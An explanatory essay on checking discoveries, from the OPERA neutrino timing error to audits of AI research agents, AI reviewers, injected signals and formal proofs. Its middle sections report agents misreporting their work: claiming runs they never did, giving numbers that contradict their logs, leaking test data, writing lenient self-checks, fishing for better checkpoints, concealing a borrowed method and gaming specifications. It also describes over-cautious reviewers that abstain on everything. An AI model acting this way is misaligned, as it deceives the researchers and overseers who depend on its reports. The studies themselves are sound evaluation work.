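Physicists faced an easier version of the problem in 2011, because they could produce as many new signals as they needed. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending a beam of neutrinos, which are particles that barely interact with matter, through 730 kilometres of rock to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. On 23 September, the team running the OPERA detector there announced that the neutrinos appeared to travel slightly faster than light, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity.

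Light would need about 2.4 million nanoseconds for the journey. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) quotes a version of the result in which the neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 7.8 nanoseconds and the estimated uncertainty from the equipment was about the same, so the difference was more than five times the combined uncertainty. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrino events. The OPERA team had spent months looking for an error and asked other physicists to examine the result and make independent measurements.

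The beam was one suspected source of error. CERN's protons produced the neutrinos in bursts lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, so nobody could tell when a particular neutrino set out, and the team had to compare the overall shape of the bursts with the pattern of arrivals. In October and November CERN therefore sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, and OPERA matched 20 neutrinos to the pulses that produced them. The anomaly remained, but the new data came from the same detector and clock. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012) says that the test ruled out one possible source of error but that the result still needed independent measurement.

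The neutrinos seemed to arrive early because the detector's clock ran about 73 nanoseconds late. A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to the underground detector through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, which they later corrected, explain that one optical cable was not properly connected. Less light reached the receiving circuit, so it took longer to respond. The team had measured the delay correctly in 2006 and 2007, but the connection changed after that, and they discovered the difference when they began measuring it again in December 2011.

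The second fault was in the oscillator that the detector relied on between time signals. It ran fast by about one part in eight million, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive late. Strassler (2012) explains that this partly cancelled the first fault, reducing the shift from 73 nanoseconds to roughly the 60 that OPERA had reported.

Many of the team's internal checks could not have detected the bad connection. These checks compared day with night, one season with others, and strong bursts with weak ones. The connection delayed the clock by about the same amount throughout, so it shifted both sides of each comparison equally. Collecting more neutrinos would have reduced only the statistical uncertainty.

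### How other detectors settled it

The discovery of a loose cable in December did not show how long it had been loose. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) used LVD, another detector about 160 metres away in the same laboratory, to establish that it had been loose for three years. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, occasionally pass horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both detectors. The two teams compared the times at which each detector recorded 306 of these muons between 2007 and 2012. From August 2008 to December 2011, OPERA's times were off by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds compared with the periods before and after.

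This check did not use the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN, so errors in either could not have affected it. It also used old data that the teams had first examined to look for very large cosmic-ray showers.

ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso, had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses of 2011. On average they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of 4.9 nanoseconds from statistics and 9.0 nanoseconds from the equipment. This average agreed with the speed of light and disagreed strongly with OPERA's original result. Seven neutrinos were enough because each had a known starting time and ICARUS did not use the faulty connection.

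The timing of ICARUS was only partly independent of OPERA's, although CERN described it as independent. Both experiments used the same beam, the same timing equipment at CERN and the same GPS link between the laboratories. If any of these had caused the anomaly, ICARUS would probably have reproduced it. OPERA's faults were in its underground equipment, which ICARUS did not share.

ICARUS had also tested the claim without timing the neutrinos. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS found no such pairs, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. This evidence relied on a theoretical argument, but faults in the clocks could not affect it.

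In May 2012, CERN sent another special beam to Gran Sasso, where four detectors all measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives a difference of 0.1 nanoseconds from light's travel time, based on 25 neutrinos, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam using the 2012 dedicated data* (2012) gives 0.6 nanoseconds. The equipment uncertainty was about 3 nanoseconds for OPERA and slightly less for ICARUS.

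### Agreement between AI models

Using a second AI agent to check the first costs far less than another detector, but the two agents may share faults. This can happen even if their models come from different companies and share no code, because companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

Models from different developers have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four developers about a hundred papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. They scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In materials science, hypotheses from different developers' models scored 0.64, and repeated answers from a single model scored 0.72. In biology the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models, rather than all ten from one model, raised the effective number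 of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

Shared errors are better evidence that models are not independent than similar hypotheses are, since similar hypotheses may be correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models will agree on an answer that is wrongly marked as incorrect. Still, the results give no reason to expect better models to be more independent checkers.

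When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

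Forecasts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions about future events. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from other research. The models are now old, and the measure exaggerates how alike they are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

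Reviewing a paper is somewhat like checking a discovery. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. Overlap can be a good sign if both reviewers have found the same real error, and human reviewers may overlap less partly because journal editors often choose people with different expertise. But a panel of three AI models probably finds fewer distinct problems than three independent reviewers would.

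How closely AI models agree depends on what they are judging. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models from three developers agreed closely on whether a review had found an error on a known list, with correlations of about 0.9. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the models had to judge for themselves whether a criticism was valid. More worrying, two models judging literature reviews in *LitReview Arena* (2026) agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every quality they assessed, including some on which they matched human experts poorly. The paper suggests that both models were rewarding polish over substance.

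None of these studies measured how often two agents miss the same artefact in scientific data, so the figure of one half in the opening example is only an illustration. The example still shows that adding more agents might help little. Suppose a third agent also detects true effects with probability 0.8 but misses the same five artefacts as the second. It will pass 5.1 true findings and all 5 false ones, so the share of true findings will fall from 56 to 51 percent, even though three agents now agree on every surviving finding. A third check that passed as many true findings but caught 95 percent of those five artefacts would raise the share to 95 percent.

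An operator can make a second agent more independent by giving it the question and the raw data but not the first agent's code or conclusions. The second agent then can't copy a bug or start from the answer it is supposed to test, though it may still make the same mistake on its own. Disagreement between the agents is often more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong and a person can look for the reason. If they agree, the next check should use something neither agent supplied or chose, such as a fresh sample or a measurement by another laboratory.

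## How often AI research agents report false or overstated findings

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents open research problems and examined the resulting papers, in most cases alongside the code and logs. The groups found that agents often misreport their own work. These studies don't directly measure how often the agents' conclusions are false. If an agent reports ten training runs after making nine, that statement is false, but its main finding may still be right.

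### Integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up problems based on their own papers. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent could tackle all of them by writing and running code. Nine agents each wrote one paper on every problem. Four ran on Anthropic's models, two on OpenAI's and three on open-weight models. For each problem, the agents received the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions their own paper had to meet. They could search the internet and had no time limit.

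The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants. It graded every paper four times, together with the code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 had integrity defects, which are faults that make a paper untrustworthy whatever its result. Many of those papers had several defects.

| Integrity defect | Papers affected (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper describes something different from what the code does | 90 |
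| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The agent claims work that it did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a comparison | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's reasons. One agent reported training a model for 400 epochs (passes through the data), but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeats but had run nine, and a third described a term in its model that the final simulation never used.

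Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 numerical results by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. One agent gave 1.57 as the factor by which its method increased the resources a quantum circuit needed, but in its files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that about 30 percent of the numerical results in their second batch of papers lacked the right source.

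The exact failure rate depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models, and Claude found even fewer in them than Astra had, so favouritism is unlikely to explain why Astra came first in its own grading.

The scientists also read some of the papers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with the automated grading on every point about whether a paper had achieved its goal. This agreement is good evidence that the papers fell short scientifically, but weaker evidence for the integrity verdicts, which depended on code and logs the scientists did not judge.

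### A training method and two conference papers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO.

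On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents nonetheless wrote as if they had succeeded, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves. The test covered one problem, so the results could be quite different on another.

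In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for GPUs.

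An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent did all the engineering without help, but it used small or artificial datasets and gave up on its best ideas within hours. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses. The graders may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the questions. But both were confident in their verdicts, and an AI reviewer that the agent consulted throughout never recommended acceptance either.

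Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agent to hide or misrepresent results. It started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. By contrast, none of the 15 papers that the same model wrote for Lee and colleagues passed the integrity audit. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its records. The agent in the Kirgis study was also told to double-check its subagents (helper agents to which it delegated work), and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results.

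In MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark, coding agents reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of tasks. Lee and colleagues, who cite this result, found a similar failure rate.

### Failures that only the code and logs reveal

Invented data are hard to spot in a finished paper because a made-up number looks like any other. The clearest cases in *Into the Unknown* are two papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3, in which the agents typed results into the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only six numbers with no source, and even those may have been computed but never saved. Agents seem to invent procedures much more often than data, judging by the 68 papers that claimed work nobody had done.

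Errors in code can mislead the agent as well as the reader. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the launch program's list rather than the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking of some kind in 58.

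Selecting the best of many runs is another form of the look-elsewhere effect. Both agents in Epoch AI's test repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised the improvement would be false. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

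Test data leakage occurs when information from held-out data influences the method the data are supposed to test. Lee and colleagues found 23 papers in which agents used held-out data during development. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who counted failed criteria rather than papers, describe this kind of fault as rare. Papers normally state that the test data were separate, so readers have to check the code to find out whether they were.

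A model can also learn the answer from its training data. Epoch AI later gave its task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the provided code for the name "SDPO". Its write-up presented the method without mentioning SDPO.

To check a number in an agent's paper, an auditor has to find out which run produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried only searching the agent's files for each reported number, and this accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because nearly all of them were somewhere in the files. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers 800 agent runs on 100 research tasks, also concludes that detecting such failures requires comparing the paper with everything the agent produced. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against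 relying on an automated reviewer alone and reports three kinds of failure that reviewers found when they could inspect the underlying files.

### Failures that a careful reader can catch

A weak baseline, meaning a poor method chosen for comparison, makes a new method look better than it is. In the study of personas, the agent's main claim no longer held when the agent gave a competing method the same training budget. Readers can notice an unequal comparison if the paper states both budgets. Misreported baseline results, which Lee and colleagues found in 15 papers, are much harder to notice without the logs.

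False citations are easier to check because a reader can look them up. *FARS* (2026), an account of an automated system that wrote 166 papers, describes some references that look plausible but do not exist and others that are real papers but don't support the claim. The second kind takes longer to catch because someone has to read the cited paper.

Missing citations can be just as misleading, because an expert may recognise the uncredited source but other readers probably won't. Both agents in the original Epoch AI test barely acknowledged the earlier work they had based their methods on. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) cites a study in which Gupta and colleagues examined 50 AI-generated research documents and found that 24 percent borrowed substantially from existing work without proper credit.

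Readers can usually tell from the paper itself when its conclusions go beyond its results. In the study of changing data, the agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent may have reported its experiments accurately, but six failed attempts are weak evidence that no other signal would work.

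### Whether newer models do better

*Into the Unknown* tested models on the same problems, so their results can be compared directly. The last column shows how many of the scientists' conditions for a complete and successful paper each model met.

| Model | Papers passing the integrity audit (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Scientists' conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
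| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The newest model from each of the two American companies did best on both measures, but better research did not always come with more accurate reporting. Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' conditions than Opus 4.8 but fewer of the integrity criteria, and the large improvement came only with Opus 5.5. Working longer did not seem to help either. When Lee and colleagues compared the same agent's runs on different problems, the longer runs scored no better.

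The improvement in Opus 5.5 may also be smaller than it looks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to match each number in a paper with the result it describes. It confirmed 76 percent of Astra's numbers and 63 percent of Sol's, but only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's. They hypothesize that the judge checked a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly, and missed problems in the rest. However, the program misses many numbers that people can trace, and the way an agent labels its files affects how many the program matches.

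### How often human researchers make the same errors

Lee and colleagues, Owen and Bye, and Kirgis and colleagues did not run the same checks on human-written papers, so we can't tell from their studies whether agents misreport their work more often than people do.

Papers written by people also contain errors of this kind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that used software to recalculate about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers from the other statistics reported with them. About half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. In *Into the Unknown*, 63 percent of the papers had numbers that contradicted the agent's records, but the two figures come from very different tests. The psychology software could only compare numbers within a paper, so it would have missed a wrong value that was consistent with the others. An audit of the researchers' files might have found many more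 errors.

The pass mark in *Into the Unknown* was also strict. The judge checked each paper against about 18 integrity criteria, and a paper that failed any one of them failed the audit. A human researcher with an independent 5 percent chance of failing each criterion would fail about 60 percent of the time, so the figure of 114 out of 135 is less shocking than it first appears. But the weaker agents still did badly under a looser standard. When Lee and colleagues tried a pass mark of 90 percent, which allows an occasional slip, six of the nine agents still had no passing papers.

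Maier's experiment with 936 agents did score human and AI papers the same way, but it used only their text, so the scoring would have missed most of the failures described above. A fairer comparison would give the same judge human papers with complete code and logs. Few researchers keep records that detailed, and those who do are probably more careful than average.

### Findings that held up

Some AI findings have survived tests outside the system that produced them. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of superbug resistance that matched experiments José Penadés's laboratory had already done. Ding and colleagues also mention Robin and CRISPR-GPT, two biomedical systems whose laboratory-tested work has produced candidates for further study. An older example is Adam, a robot scientist that worked on yeast genetics and in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific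 knowledge autonomously. It recorded its hypotheses in a machine-readable form.

Claims about faster programs are easier to test. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition system as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 found several improvements. Each solution was scored over 200 runs, so the results are unlikely to be due to luck. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly just shortened the training schedule. According to the title, Fable also engages in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A model that produces real improvements can therefore still need monitoring.

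The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a similar task, asking them to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needed to reach a fixed level of error. Before the agents started, the company retested the baseline under its own rules. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the company's test, so the agents had to beat 3,290. The most successful changes were to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

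FunSearch, a system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems, made advances by running each program and keeping the ones that scored well. An automatic test like this can reject a bad idea without relying on the model's own evaluation.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these successes, because the number of unreported failures is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about AI-written papers that pass peer review, because a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, is one of the few for which the number of submissions is known. Its developers submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

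External tests are also rare in systems that use their own results to choose the next experiment. Ding and colleagues classed nine systems as working in such a closed loop. Seven only reran their own procedures, and an eighth had results described as validated but no outside check. The ninth tested its results against physical measurements as it worked, but it was built before language-model agents existed.

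## Checking by machine: AI reviewers, planted signals and formal proof

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had to trace numbers by hand to find those that the agents' files did not support. Nobody can do that for every paper an agent writes, so researchers want checks that run as fast as the agents do. They can have other AI models review a finding, or hide known signals in the data to see whether the analysis recovers them. In mathematics, they can also use software to check every step of a proof. Of these checks, only formal proof can establish that a finding is true, and people must still confirm exactly what the software has proved.

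### Reviewers that answer "uncertain"

In a propose-critique-falsify system, AI models in separate roles propose a claim, criticise it and try to refute it, and the system then gives a verdict. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tested whether this reduces the false discovery rate. It had five language models judge biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and the novelty of ideas.

The main effect was that models began answering "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. False negatives rose sharply because the models failed to accept many valid claims. In many test conditions, it was impossible to calculate a false discovery rate.

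The rate is the share of accepted claims that are false, so for a reviewer that accepts nothing it is zero divided by zero. Take the 18 findings that survived the strictest statistical threshold in the earlier example, of which 8 were true and 10 came from faults. Four imaginary reviewers might treat them like this:

| Reviewer | True findings accepted (of 8) | False findings accepted (of 10) | False discovery rate |
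|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about everything | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Accepts only the safest finding | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Makes a few mistakes | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Accepts everything | 8 | 10 | 56% |

The third reviewer is easily the most useful, but the second has a lower false discovery rate. The rate is undefined for a reviewer that accepts nothing, and statisticians often count it as zero, which would give that reviewer a perfect score. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if the reviewer also accepted a decent share of the true findings, which is called recall.

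In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were too cautious, but GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A reviewer that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it is given, so that figure probably reflects the mix of claims more than GPT-5.4's judgement. These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may behave differently. But an operator who swaps one model for another in such a system can't assume that its error rates will stay the same.

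Repeatedly asking a model to refine its own work was even worse, raising the false discovery rate for every model tested. One possible reason is that a model can respond to criticism by rewording a claim to make it harder to attack, without finding new evidence that it is true.

### When "uncertain" is the right answer

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) argues for keeping a third verdict, besides "true" and "false", for claims that relevant studies address but do not resolve. Forcing a reviewer to choose between the two would eliminate abstentions, but it would also produce confident verdicts on claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The paper treats a lack of evidence differently, as a reason not to accept the claim.

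*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil and Serpedin, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into the smallest conditions that must all hold, compares each with the available evidence, and then supports the claim, rejects it or abstains. Accuracy varied only modestly between models. Letting the system abstain when its confidence was low reduced errors much more than changing the model did, though it left some claims unanswered.

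A user can then explicitly choose how cautious the reviewer should be. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, combine scores from several agents and lower the score when the agents disagree. They set the acceptance threshold so that the expected false discovery rate provably stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 2 percent, their method still accepted 71.7 percent of the true claims, compared with 47.4 percent for simpler methods.

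This is a much better way to report a reviewer's performance, because it gives both numbers. However, setting the threshold requires claims with known answers, and the guarantee carries over only to new claims that resemble them. Surprising discoveries are the least likely to resemble them. Disagreement between agents is also a poor warning when they all make the same mistake, as models often do.

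An "uncertain" verdict does harm if nobody follows it up, because any true claims given that verdict are lost just as if the reviewer had rejected them. If a person or laboratory does check the uncertain claims, the reviewer has at least separated them from the claims it could judge. A reviewer that marks all 18 findings "uncertain" leaves every one of them for someone else to check.

### Reviewers that run tests

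A reviewer that runs an experiment can find out something a paper doesn't contain, rather than only judging from the text whether the paper is plausible.

*AIGS* (2024) describes an early system of this second sort. Its falsification agent reads the record of earlier experiments, picks those in which performance rose or fell sharply, and proposes a principle that might explain the change. It then runs a limited number of ablations, each testing a single factor, and keeps the principle only if the results are consistent with it. Ding and colleagues describe another system, Popper, which designs statistical tests that could refute a hypothesis and runs them in sequence. They consider it the clearest example so far of scoring a hypothesis on its validity rather than on how good it sounds.

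Some checks don't need a model's judgement. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research agent whose work has to pass conditions written as ordinary code. If a draft fails one, the agent receives the reason and has to continue until the draft passes or the agent runs out of steps. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections occurred because the agent had run a broad set of analyses and the draft presented a non-significant result as a finding. Only one rejection concerned a number without a proper source.

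Code like this gives the same verdict every time, and an agent can't change that verdict by arguing. But it only enforces rules that somebody thought to write, so a draft can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the world.

AI agents also tend not to look for evidence outside the conditions they started with. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examined agents that proposed general rules from data. None of the agents working on open-ended tasks tested its rule under conditions different from those in which it had found the rule, and only such a test would have exposed the errors. The study was small and shows only that this happens, not how often. The paper recommends running at least one such test, which takes little effort, before anyone accepts a new scientific claim.

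### Language models as judges of SETI candidates

Breakthrough Listen has started testing AI reviewers on radio signals. Croft describes a framework called SETI Bench, which gives vision-language models (language models that also accept images) the spectrogram of a candidate signal. Each model has to classify the signal and give reasons, such as whether the signal also appears when the telescope points away from the star.

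In early examples, the models correctly rejected interference that was visible in both the "on" and "off" recordings, and gave that as the reason. The result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, since simple software has applied it for years. The Proxima Centauri signal would be harder to reject. It appeared only in the "on" recordings, and the evidence against it was dozens of similar signals at other frequencies, which would be missing if a model were given only one image.

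The team is trying several ways to improve the models, including adding experts' advice to the prompt, giving labelled examples and retraining open models. It plans to compare the models' performance with the older software's before relying on them widely.

These models are also limited by how much computation they need. A model that needs seconds to examine one image can't keep up with a telescope, but it could examine the handful of candidates an hour that a faster program selects. Croft expects such systems to work in layers, with models that need little computation examining everything and more demanding ones examining what is left. The second layer can reduce false positives, but it can't recover a real signal that the first layer rejected.

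### Planting signals to see what gets lost

The Breakthrough Listen team will test its language models by injection and recovery. Researchers add artificial signals to real data, run the normal search and count how many the search finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, it probably misses about a tenth of real signals of that kind and strength. This is one of the few ways to measure false negatives in a field with no confirmed detections. SETI researchers have no genuine signals from distant technology to practice on except those from spacecraft such as Voyager 1.

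A good test varies the planted signals, because a search that reliably finds strong signals can still miss faint ones. Croft lists strength, drift rate, bandwidth and intermittency as properties to vary. The results then show which kinds of signal the search can detect, rather than giving it a single score. Jacobson-Bell and colleagues used such a test to show that GLOBULAR, their program for removing common interference, also removed some of the planted signals.

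Planting very strange signals can reveal assumptions built into software. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile finds asteroids and comets by linking sightings into orbits, using software designed for objects moved only by gravity. Croft describes a test in which researchers gave simulated objects an extra push. When the push was no stronger than that of the most active known comets, the software linked the objects at 96 percent or more of its usual rate. It failed only when the push was at least ten times stronger than anything in the natural population. This is reassuring for comet counts, but it also means that the software would discard an alien spacecraft that manoeuvred hard enough, so Croft suggests that searches for such spacecraft also treat objects that "disappear" as candidates.

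### The contest that rewarded the wrong skill

In 2021, Breakthrough Listen put a large set of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope on Kaggle, a website that hosts data analysis competitions. It had planted simulated signals in some of them and invited anyone to build a detector. More than 750 teams took part.

Partway through, a leak in the test data forced the organisers to reset the contest. The winning solution after the reset exploited subtle features of how the organisers had inserted the signals. Its score therefore partly measured how well it recognised signs of insertion, which would not help it find a real transmission.

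This can happen without any cheating, because a neural network learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, and a faint trace of the editing software separates them as well as a signal does. Croft concludes that the hard part was producing artificial signals realistic enough for the results to carry over to real data. A useful control would be to put some recordings through the whole insertion procedure with the signal's strength set to zero, since a detector that responds to those recordings is detecting the procedure.

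The same problem would arise if an operator planted a false result in a dataset to test an AI research agent. An agent that can read the files might notice a recent modification date or a column with too many decimal places. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6 Astra searched Epoch AI's code for the name of the method it was supposed to invent.

### Blind injection

Gravitational-wave astronomers have used planted signals to test people as well as software. Their detectors measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors, and a small group can imitate a wave by nudging the mirrors. In a blind injection, the group doesn't tell its colleagues when, or even whether, it has done this.

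On 16 September 2010, the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded a planted signal that looked like two dense objects spiralling into each other. Scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They analysed it for six months and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. They learned that it was planted only in March 2011, when the leaders of the project opened a sealed envelope.

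An ordinary injection test would have shown only that the software could find the signal. The Big Dog also tested whether several hundred people could agree on what the signal was, rule out faults and decide that the evidence was strong enough to publish. They worked for months on a signal that did not exist. When the LIGO detectors recorded their first real gravitational wave in September 2015, one of the scientists' first tasks was to establish that nobody had planted it.

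Something similar could work for a laboratory that relies on AI agents. The operator could hide a realistic effect in one dataset to test whether the agents and the people reviewing them miss discoveries. A fault hidden in another dataset, such as a mislabelled file, would test whether they accept artefacts.

An injection test shows only how well a search recovers the kinds of signal that were planted. Croft makes this point about technosignatures, whose form is unknown, and it applies to surprising findings in general. A discovery that testers can imagine well enough to fake is less surprising than some of the discoveries they would like to make. Before 1967, a tester at Cambridge would have planted twinkling quasars, and a search that recovered all of them might still have rejected the first pulsar.

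### What a proof assistant checks

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. The software then checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. A writer can skip a step by typing "sorry", and Lean will flag the gap. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry". Lean had therefore checked every step, and the ten formal theorems are proved.

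OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the same model found the arguments and wrote the Lean versions. This would be a serious weakness with AI reviewers, because a model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks them. It hardly matters with Lean, which applies the same rules to every step and would accept or reject the same proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

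The number of attempts doesn't affect the validity of a formal proof either. If an agent tries 4,000 proofs and Lean accepts one, that one is still a proof, whereas the best result from 4,000 statistical tests is weak evidence because of the look-elsewhere effect.

Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how AI sped it up. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the work was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Experts concluded that the formalisation was sound, and by November the same job took 30 hours.

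Formalisation also gives some idea of how many errors human checking misses. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and the theorem, which mathematicians had relied on for decades, was correct.

### Proving the right statement

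Lean can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author thinks it means. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks familiar but means something else. A theorem can also include assumptions that contradict each other, in which case it applies to nothing and is very easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof in either case, because the proof is valid for the theorem as written.

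A person who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Someone checking whether Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem can skip nearly all of the 13 million lines, as long as the final statement is the right one and the proof adds no axioms of its own.

A paper that comes with a formal proof has to be checked separately from the proof. In September, OpenAI announced that a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. It published the result as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as a formal version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two.

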